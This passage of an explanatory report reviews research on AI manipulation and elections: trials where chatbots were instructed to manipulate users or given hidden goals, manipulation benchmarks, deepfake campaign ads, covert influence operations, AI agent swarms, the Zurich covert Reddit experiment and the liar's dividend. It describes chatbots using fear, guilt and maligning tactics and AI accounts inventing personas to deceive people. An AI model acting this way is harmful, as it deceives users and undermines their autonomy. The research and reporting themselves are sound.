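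In health, people who talked with the goal-only chatbot were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. The cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive on this topic. Participants also found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions. They rated the manipulative version as more helpful and knowledgeable, so it may have done better on both belief measures partly because it was less tedious to talk to.

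Instructing the chatbot to manipulate had a large effect on what it wrote but a much smaller effect on participants. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the eight tactics, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. Participants' results with the instructed and uninstructed chatbots differed by more than chance would easily explain on only three of the 12 measures: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. None of the differences in petitions, advice or money was statistically clear.

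Still, the manipulative chatbot did at least as well as the other chatbot on all 12 measures, which suggests a small advantage that the separate comparisons could not detect. The measures overlap because the same people rated their beliefs and received the offers, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. Any advantage might also come from the other chatbot's instruction not to deceive, rather than from the eight tactics.

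Participants in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants differed on five of 12 measures. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to agree in principle or give up money, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the experimental groups, so they do not show that manipulation itself works better in one country. The policies and funds also differed between India and the other two countries.

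### Why more tactics did not reliably mean more influence

The researchers checked whether conversations containing a particular tactic were more likely to change a participant's mind. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and actions, while maligning a group and casting doubt on outside sources were associated with more change in beliefs. If some tactics increase a chatbot's influence and others reduce it, the total number of tactics it uses is a poor guide to its influence.

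These correlations do not prove that fear and guilt put people off. A chatbot may use these tactics when someone is already resisting. The team also tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some links may be due to chance.

Much of the persuasion may have come from something other than the eight tactics. Even when the chatbot was told to manipulate, about 70% of its replies contained none of them. The eight tactics do not include a one-sided selection of true facts, although facts worked best in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

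Scoring errors could also hide a link between tactics and influence. The AI judge was correct on about 94.8% of clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. People found these replies difficult to judge too. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero. Random scoring errors pull a correlation towards zero, so the true link may be stronger than it appears. Such errors do not easily explain why the correlations for fear and guilt ran in the opposite direction from the one for maligning.

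### Other trials of manipulative assistants

A smaller trial also found that a chatbot with a hidden goal could influence people without being given a list of manipulative tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. GPT-4o gave some participants neutral help, while for others it had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. In some of the hidden-goal conversations, it also had a list of psychological tactics.

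In the financial decisions, about 60% of responses shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative version. The figure for neutral help was 28% in the paper's results and 36% in its abstract. In the emotional decisions, about 42% shifted with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with neutral help.

This comparison is a weaker test of tactics than it seems. Even without the list, GPT-4o had instructions to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy, so the list may have added little. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of participants who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the version without it.

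Advice without a hidden goal may leave choices unchanged. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Participants found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than another person's. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

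The best evidence that technique matters comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. This rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was told to persuade, but only to 40.7% when it was also told to hide what it was doing. Both persuasion conditions had the same goal, but the chatbot used persuasive techniques less heavily when told to hide what it was doing, which accounted statistically for 57% of the gap between them.

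Raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly were the techniques most closely associated with customers choosing a sponsored book. Neither is among Google DeepMind's eight tactics, and both can pass for ordinary advice. A test for only guilt, fear and false urgency would miss them. Because the chatbots chose their own techniques, the study cannot rule out that customers who were easier to persuade also led the chatbots to raise more doubts about other books.

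One study does report that stronger manipulation has a stronger effect. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) tested replies at three levels of manipulative intensity on 120 people, and its index of "behavioral vulnerability" rose with each level. But the index combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions, so an upsetting message could raise it without changing anyone's decision. The paper also gives the correlation between intensity and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

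People can notice a manipulative tactic and still go along with it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. They flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time and complied with 77% of the recommendations that came with it. They flagged claims to human feelings or experience more often, 14% of the time, but still complied in 73% of cases. The chatbot used these tactics on everyone in the trial, so it is unclear how many would have followed the same advice from an honest chatbot.

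### Small stakes and invented products

Ethical limits on experiments with volunteers kept the stakes small. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and the most a participant could give up was a few dollars. Sabour and colleagues used only hypothetical decisions and excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be the easiest for a real manipulator to exploit.

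It is hard to tell whether such experiments overstate or understate the danger. Participants could not compare the chatbot's claims about invented products with their own experience, and those in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window to check what it said. Both limits probably made persuasion easier. But Google DeepMind tested a single text conversation, while a real manipulator could work on someone for weeks, learn more about them and use a familiar voice.

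People's responses to the offers of action are also an imperfect measure of influence. In the finance experiments, people could invest their bonus in whatever plan they had chosen, even if they had rejected the fund the chatbot promoted. Talking through the decision may have made them more confident in their own plans.

### What tests without human participants can show

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases for comparing models. Many benchmarks of manipulation use one language model to play the user and another to judge the conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each and scores them on 15 tactics. Running this many tests with volunteers would be slow and expensive, and simulated users also let researchers test situations that could harm a real person.

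Such tests can show how models differ under the same conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest manipulation scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, which suggests that more capable models need not be more manipulative.

Yue and colleagues also found a correlation of about −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the simulated user's resistance. Versions of GPT-4o played the user and scored both the manipulation and the resistance, so the correlation may mostly reflect how GPT-4o represents manipulation rather than how well counting tactics would predict influence on people.

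With real people, the link between manipulative tactics and influence almost disappears. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, with or without a hidden incentive behind its answers. They then scored the conversations using methods from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.14.

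Noise in people's ratings does not fully explain this. When the researchers asked four language models to predict each person's final rating, the predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The models had an advantage because they saw the initial rating, which limits how far someone can move in each direction. But the result suggests that conversations contain clues to their effect that a search for tactics misses.

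Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them. The researchers think this is because simulated participants converse differently from real ones.

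Asking a model what it would do can be just as misleading. When Maier and colleagues put the lottery question to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with people, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did.

Even a model's propensity to manipulate depends heavily on the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in six settings, including negotiations and tasks the models carried out as agents. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

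## What has AI done in real elections?

Political parties and covert propagandists have both used AI in elections since 2024. The amount of material has grown quickly, especially in the United States, where campaigns spent at least $137 million on advertisements made partly with AI before the 2026 midterm elections. There is much less evidence about whether any of it changed votes. Most published figures are counts of advertisements, posts or dollars, and few studies have measured how many people saw the material or how it affected their opinions.

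### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway, but the call strengthened fears that deepfakes would deceive voters on a large scale before the presidential election in November.

Brookings, a research institute that collected examples of AI in the campaign, saw no widespread use of it to deceive voters in the general election. Its archive included a deepfake in an attack advertisement, altered images from a candidate for governor and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model.

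Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 election deepfakes from several countries for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to read out typed messages at meetings. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged that people could have made the deceptive examples cheaply without AI.

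Prominent politicians did not need AI to spread false claims. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, pointed to Donald Trump's repeated false claim about a scheme to bring illegal immigrants into the country to vote. By October 2024, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about non-citizens voting.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections in Europe, according to VICE. It counted 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and European Parliament campaigns.

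All these conclusions rest on known examples. A collection of public posts misses private messages and any fake so convincing that nobody reported it. Brookings argued that researchers still understood little about AI's effect on elections.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The most detailed figures on AI in American campaign advertising come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a Wesleyan University research group. It found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the whole 2024 campaign. It published its first count for the midterms in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and a second in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the October figures.

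| Count published | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of advertisements | Democratic share | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The remaining advertisements came from independent candidates and groups without a clear party. The Republican and Democratic shares include advertisements from outside groups that support each party's candidates.

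The researchers looked for AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for deepfakes and other AI visuals. By September they also included advertisements that their staff had flagged and the team had confirmed. AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising, estimated how much each advertisement cost to run on television, streaming services and websites.

These methods undercount AI use, as the researchers acknowledge. An AI-made background or a script drafted by a language model can go unnoticed more easily than a deepfake of a rival candidate. Part of the growth since May may also come from closer inspection, because the staff had only just begun checking advertisements when the first count appeared. But better detection does not explain all of the growth, because 20 of the 33 advertisements in the May count had first run since the beginning of April.

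The share of advertisements with a disclaimer is probably overstated, because a search for disclaimers finds the advertisements that have them. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, link the missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws.

The count may also exaggerate the difference between the parties if Democrats used AI in less visible ways. Axios (2026), in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, cites a finding that 49% of Democratic consultants used AI daily in their work. The figure for Republicans was higher, and some of their uses were also invisible to viewers. Republican campaigns used Aaru, for example, a service that simulates groups of voters with AI agents so that campaigns can ask them about a candidate or test an advertisement. Differences in detection alone are unlikely to explain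 an imbalance as large as 81% to 12%.

The spending figures estimate the cost of running advertisements that used AI, including the full cost of any that used it for only one scene. The $19.7 million in the May count was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), advertising in Senate races alone came to about $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times the AI total for the whole campaign.

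*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a higher total, published after the election and credited to the journalism institute Poynter. It adds that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the October count, which was 81% of 220 advertisements. Reaching 90% would have required about 200 more advertisements, all Republican, yet spending rose by only a little over a third. The two percentages may therefore come from different ways of counting.

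### What the advertisements showed

Many of the advertisements put opponents in invented scenes. One in the race for governor of Maine showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) describes attack advertisements that place candidates in a wide range of compromising, fictitious situations. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that candidates in the Texas primaries used AI to mock opponents and dramatise attacks.

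James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. Citizens for Sanity posted six advertisements with AI-generated content mocking him. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. PolitiFact reported that the material appeared on screens about 1.4 million times on Facebook, but the same person may have been counted several times and may have scrolled past it every time.

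It is not always clear whether advertisements like these deceive anyone. One viewer may believe that Talarico said the words, while another may take the scene with the children as a cartoon and still come away thinking of him as an extremist. Some campaigns have also used deepfakes to show politicians repeating things they really said. In October 2025, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee used a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer repeating a remark he had made to a news outlet about the government shutdown. The quotation was accurate, but the committee invented the smiling delivery.

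Talarico tried to use the advertisements to his advantage. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply in which Talarico walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies belonging to the Chinese Communist Party. Another of his advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". However, candidates from both parties used AI in the Texas primaries.

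### Did the advertisements change votes?

Talarico won, and Republicans lost many other races. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Javaid (2026) cites those losses and Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Neither the losses nor the strategists' opinions measure the effect of an advertisement.

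An election result depends on the candidates, the economy, the president's popularity and thousands of other advertisements. Without the deepfakes of him, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the deepfakes annoyed voters or gave him something to campaign against. The Republican losses show that AI advertisements don't guarantee victory, but the advertisements could still have had a small effect in either direction.

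Strategists are not neutral judges either, because they want to protect their reputations after a defeat and sell their services before the next campaign. Their opinions also changed. In March, strategists and experts in a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the advertisements appeared effective.

Opinion polls give some reason to expect a backlash. Greenwood reports that in a survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84% objected even to a campaign using a synthetic version of its own candidate's voice. But voters often say they dislike negative advertising, and disapproval of a method does not show how they respond to a particular example.

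A campaign could measure the effect of a deepfake advertisement that makes an accusation by showing it to a random selection of households and comparing their opinions with those of households that did not see it. It would also need to show a third group a conventional advertisement making the same accusation, to separate the effect of the AI from that of the accusation. The experiment would need many voters because political advertising usually changes few votes.

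### Indonesia and Ireland

In Indonesia's 2024 election, the party Golkar used a deepfake of Suharto, the dictator who had ruled the country for three decades. He had died in 2008, so the video was clearly not a real recording. In it, he introduces himself as Indonesia's second president and endorses Golkar's candidates (NPR, 2024). The party's deputy chairman posted the video under his own name. Suharto's former son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, then won the presidency with Golkar's support.

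The video may have appealed to nostalgia for Suharto, but Prabowo was a well-known former general with a large coalition behind him. His victory is therefore little evidence of the video's effect, just as Talarico's is little evidence of the effect of the advertisements in Texas. A deepfake can, however, seek to influence voters without misleading them about where it came from, as this one did.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video imitating a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing her withdrawal. Supporters who believed it would have had no reason to vote. Connolly denounced the video, Facebook's owner Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. The video could not have decided the result given that margin, but it might have mattered in a close race if it had kept a few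 thousand people at home.

### Covert influence operations

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to shape public opinion under false identities. Before language models, these operations needed staff to write articles, run accounts and pass for locals in a foreign language, but AI now does much of this work.

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University studied DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and published articles under the names of invented journalists. They compared its articles from before and after it began using a language model to rewrite stories from other outlets. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

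The operation could therefore produce more propaganda without an obvious loss of quality, though this does not mean that more people read it. The site had its greatest success when American politicians repeated a false story it had helped to spread, that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with aid money. A few prominent people can give a story far more readers than hundreds of extra articles on an obscure website.

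Chatbot companies can see part of this activity because operators leave records when they use the companies' models. In August 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035. The operators had used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites posing as progressive or conservative news outlets, and short comments in English and Spanish for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. The subjects included the war in Gaza and both candidates in the US presidential election.

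OpenAI reported that most of Storm-2035's posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign of people sharing the operation's articles on social media. It rated the operation at the low end of category 2 on the Breakout Scale, devised by the researcher Ben Nimmo, because the operation had posted on several platforms without reaching a substantial audience. The scale runs from category 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to category 6, for an operation that provokes a policy response or a call for violence.

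Likes and shares are only a rough measure of an audience, since most people who read a post do not react to it. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products. An operator with a downloadable model can generate the same comments on a private computer, and no AI company will have a record of it.

### Swarms of AI agents

Older networks of fake accounts often posted identical messages, which made them fairly easy for platforms to find. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe a more capable successor in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026. In a swarm, each AI agent keeps a stable identity and a memory of what it has said. The agents pursue a common goal but vary their tone and content, adjust to people's reactions, and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

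Schroeder and colleagues are particularly worried about false consensus. People treat what others seem to think as evidence, especially on subjects they know little about. Suppose someone asks a local forum about a proposed tax, and 20 accounts reply over a week that their neighbours are all against it. The reader may treat them as 20 separate pieces of evidence, although one operator wrote them all. Even if the replies say nothing false about the tax, they deceive the reader about who is speaking.

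The agents in a swarm could also test several versions of a message in different communities, see which one attracts agreement and spread that version more widely.

The paper warns about what such systems could do but does not measure the effect of a swarm on an election. Its argument relies on existing technology, since language models can already maintain a persona and agents can already coordinate. It is less certain whether a swarm would persuade many people, because accounts that talk mostly to each other can produce a lot of apparent debate with hardly any human audience, and new accounts on most platforms start without followers.

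### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert AI accounts on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Its members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

The accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor and a third a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first estimated the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

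In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by human users. They also noted that nobody on the forum had suggested that AI was writing the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and their public complaint led to widespread criticism. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

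The comparison with humans was not a fair test. Many ordinary users write quick comments, and they choose which discussions to join, so the AI and the humans were not necessarily answering the same posts under the same conditions. A delta records what someone was prepared to say in public at that moment, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted.

Even with those weaknesses, the result looks very different from the near-zero effect of the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' field experiment. The setting probably accounts for much of the difference. Members of r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, while users in the field experiment had opened a chatbot to do something else. Covert accounts may be most persuasive where people are looking for counterarguments.

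The experiment is also a clear example of process harm, because its subjects weighed testimony about rape and racism from people who did not exist. This was a harm whether or not their opinions got worse as a result.

### Web pages written for chatbots

Some propagandists publish material that hardly anyone reads directly, but it can still reach people through chatbots. A chatbot may be trained on the material or find it in a web search while answering a question. The user then reads its claims in the chatbot's words and may never look at the source.

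The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its main English-language site averaged fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

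Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a later test, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test, 5% of the answers repeated false claims, and 8% referred to sites in the network. These references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had written little about. NewsGuard had chosen claims it knew the network was promoting, and some of its questions assumed the claims were true or asked for an article supporting them.

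The two results are compatible if chatbots are vulnerable mainly on obscure subjects. Flooding the web would then do little to change what a chatbot writes about a presidential candidate, whom thousands of news organisations cover, but it might work better on a rumour about a county election office on the morning of a vote, before any journalist has looked into it.

### What voters ask chatbots

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. The share who read AI-written election information is probably higher, because Google puts AI summaries above many of its search results, and people who read one may not think of it as using a chatbot.

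Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined records of conversations with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. In these queries, people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for.

Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested whether chatbots correctly answer questions about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. Their answers were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower when Greene asked in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The language of the question also affected whether Google showed an AI summary.

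An error rate of 5% to 8% can still affect many people. If errors were independent, someone who asked five questions would have a 23% to 34% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Most would be harmless, but a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. This harm involves no manipulation, so a campaign against deepfakes would not prevent it. The risk is higher for Spanish speakers, who may also find less official information in their own language.

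Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, examined how six chatbots responded to election conspiracy theories. According to Bode and Groome, the chatbots showed promise in rejecting these theories. This fits evidence that talking with a chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, although people who distrust official sources may not ask a chatbot about them.

### A rough estimate of the effect

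Combining Pew's figure with experimental results gives an estimate of how far chatbots might have moved the electorate. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. If 8% of American adults had each moved that far in the same direction, and nobody else had moved, the average shift would have been about 0.3 points (0.08 × 3.9).

The real effect in 2026 was probably smaller. The calculation assumes that every user talked with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, when most people were asking for facts. It also assumes that all the chatbots favoured the same side. If half had argued for each party with equal success, the average effect would have been zero. Effects also fade, and at the rate in the presidential experiment, 0.3 points would fall to 0.1 within about six weeks.

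Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Voters usually know less about a candidate for Congress than about Trump or Harris, so a chatbot may have more influence over their opinions. The 10-point shifts in Canada and Poland would give an average shift of 0.8 points instead of 0.3. Someone might also consult a chatbot many times, or pass on what it wrote to friends who never use one. The share of people who ask chatbots about elections may grow well beyond 8%.

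As in the experiments, a shift of 0.3 points on a preference scale does not mean that 0.3% of votes changed. But if the shift came from undecided voters in a few close districts, it could affect who won those districts.

### Would a successful operation be visible?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread, and warns that it may increase as AI systems become more capable. The midterm advertisements, which came later, show that open use of AI in campaigns has since become common in the United States. However, many of them were recognisable as AI, and their number does not measure how much covert manipulation takes place.

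Investigators find the covert influence operations that make mistakes, such as reusing an account or leaving a chatbot's instructions in a published article. A careful operation would not appear in OpenAI's reports or in an archive of deepfakes, so the known cases may be less effective than the unknown ones. Even when investigators find an operation, they usually cannot tell what its readers would have believed without it.

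This is a good reason not to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to believe that large hidden effects exist, because operations that failed to attract an audience would leave just as little evidence. Experiments can test covert persuasion directly, but those by Velez and colleagues and the Zurich team suggest different conclusions.

Social media companies have better evidence than anyone else. Their records show which accounts saw a fake post, how long it stayed on the screen and what those users posted afterwards. If researchers had these records, they could compare people who saw an operation's posts with similar people who did not, instead of relying on likes.

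## Does convincing AI content make people distrust what is true?

Critics worry that realistic AI content will lead people to believe fakes, doubt genuine evidence, and lose trust in news organisations and other institutions. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, people who recognise every fake video may still dismiss a real one, and they may do so without losing trust in the evening news. The best evidence concerns doubt about genuine material. In experiments, politicians gained support by falsely calling a true story fake, and warnings about deepfakes led people to doubt real videos. Effects on trust in the news media have been smaller or absent.

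### How better fakes weaken a genuine recording

Doubting a genuine recording can be reasonable. Suppose a recording appears to show a mayor taking a bribe. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the mayor is guilty depends on how likely guilt seemed beforehand, how likely such a recording would be if the mayor were guilty, and how likely it would be if the mayor were innocent.

In an invented example of 1,000 towns, 200 mayors take bribes and 800 are innocent. A genuine recording of the bribery comes out in 40 towns. Forgers fake recordings of 8 innocent mayors when convincing fakes are hard to make, and of 80 when they are easy to make. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody fakes a recording of a guilty mayor.

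| Situation | Genuine recordings | Fakes | Chance that the mayor is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are difficult to make | 40 | 8 | 40 ÷ 48 = 83% |
| Fakes are easy to make | 40 | 80 | 40 ÷ 120 = 33% |
| Fakes are easy, but a newspaper has checked the recording | 20 | 2 | 20 ÷ 22 = 91% |

The 40 genuine recordings are the same in the first two rows, but a careful viewer should find them much less convincing in the second. In the third row, the newspaper traces each recording to the person who made it. It publishes only half of the genuine ones, because it cannot confirm the rest, and it mistakenly publishes 2 of the 80 fakes. A careful viewer should find the recordings it publishes even more convincing than those in the first row.

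This works only for people who trust the newspaper. A reader who thinks it prints half of all fakes would expect it to print 20 genuine recordings and 40 fakes, and so would put the chance of guilt back at 33%. People who lose trust in institutions therefore lose one of the main ways to resolve doubts about recordings.

Viewers also don't know how many fakes exist, so they have to guess. If there were 8 fakes but viewers believed there were 80, they would put the chance of guilt at 33% when it was 83%. Overestimating the number of fakes can make viewers doubt a genuine recording as much as they would if there were that many.

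### Recordings as a check on what people say

The philosopher Don Fallis makes a similar argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021). On his account, how much information a video carries depends on how much it changes the probability that the event it shows happened. In the example, the recording raises the probability of guilt from 20% to 83% when fakes are hard to make, but only to 33% when they are easy to make. So deepfakes can reduce the information that genuine videos carry even if nobody believes a fake.

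Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), focuses more on how recordings support testimony, which is where people get most of their knowledge of public events. If the mayor and an aide disagree about what happened at a meeting, a recording can settle the matter. The possibility that one exists also gives both a reason to be honest. That incentive could weaken before anyone makes a fake, because a mayor who expects the public to dismiss any recording has less reason to fear being recorded.

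One objection is that recordings have always needed support from testimony. A genuine video of a riot can mislead if someone gives it the wrong date or city. On this view, AI makes video more like a written quotation, which people believe because they trust whoever published it, and societies established facts that way for centuries. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility* that deepfakes dominate discussion of manipulated videos, although other forms of visual disinformation are more common.

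But checking takes time and money. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026). A broadcaster can back its footage with its reputation, but a bystander who films police violence can't, so people without an institution behind them lose the most if recordings become less convincing.

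### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. As the Brennan Center explains, they expected such denials to become more believable as the public learned more about deepfakes. In experiments, these denials have often worked, although on their own they should hardly affect a careful viewer, since a guilty person has as much reason to make them as an innocent one.

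*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant either read about or watched a video of an insensitive or embarrassing remark that had caused a real scandal for one of four politicians. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it.

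In most of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or claimed that the story was fake. One version of this claim emphasised how hard it had become to know what was true, while the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the gain in support, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video.

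| What the politician claimed | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Opponents are behind the story | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a claim that the story was fake, the figure was 32% to 34%. Supporters of the politician's party, independents and supporters of the other party all became less hostile.

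The weak results for video are somewhat reassuring, since deepfakes inspired the idea of the liar's dividend. People may find video harder to dismiss. But the politicians' claims also differed, since they only had to deny a written report, whereas they had to allege that a video was a deepfake.

False claims about video produced a gain only in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%. The team suggested in a piece for Brookings that such claims might work better as awareness of deepfakes grows.

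It is less clear that people supported the politician because they doubted the story. In one experiment, 44% of participants believed the politician had made the remark when shown no response, compared with about 35% when the politician claimed the story was fake. The earlier experiments, which asked less specific questions, found no clear change. Some people may have believed the story but liked a politician who fought back.

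AI may also contribute little to the gain. Claiming that a story was misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than an ordinary denial, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. In another experiment, the team found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a larger dividend for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale,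 participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.1 to 4.4 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

However, an apology admits the drunkenness, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. In the researchers' analysis, doubts about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap. The study is still a reason not to assume that video is safe from false denials. Participants were unlikely to know the two politicians, whereas half of the videos used by Schiff and colleagues were somewhat familiar to viewers, and familiarity may make footage harder to dismiss.

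### Real footage dismissed as AI

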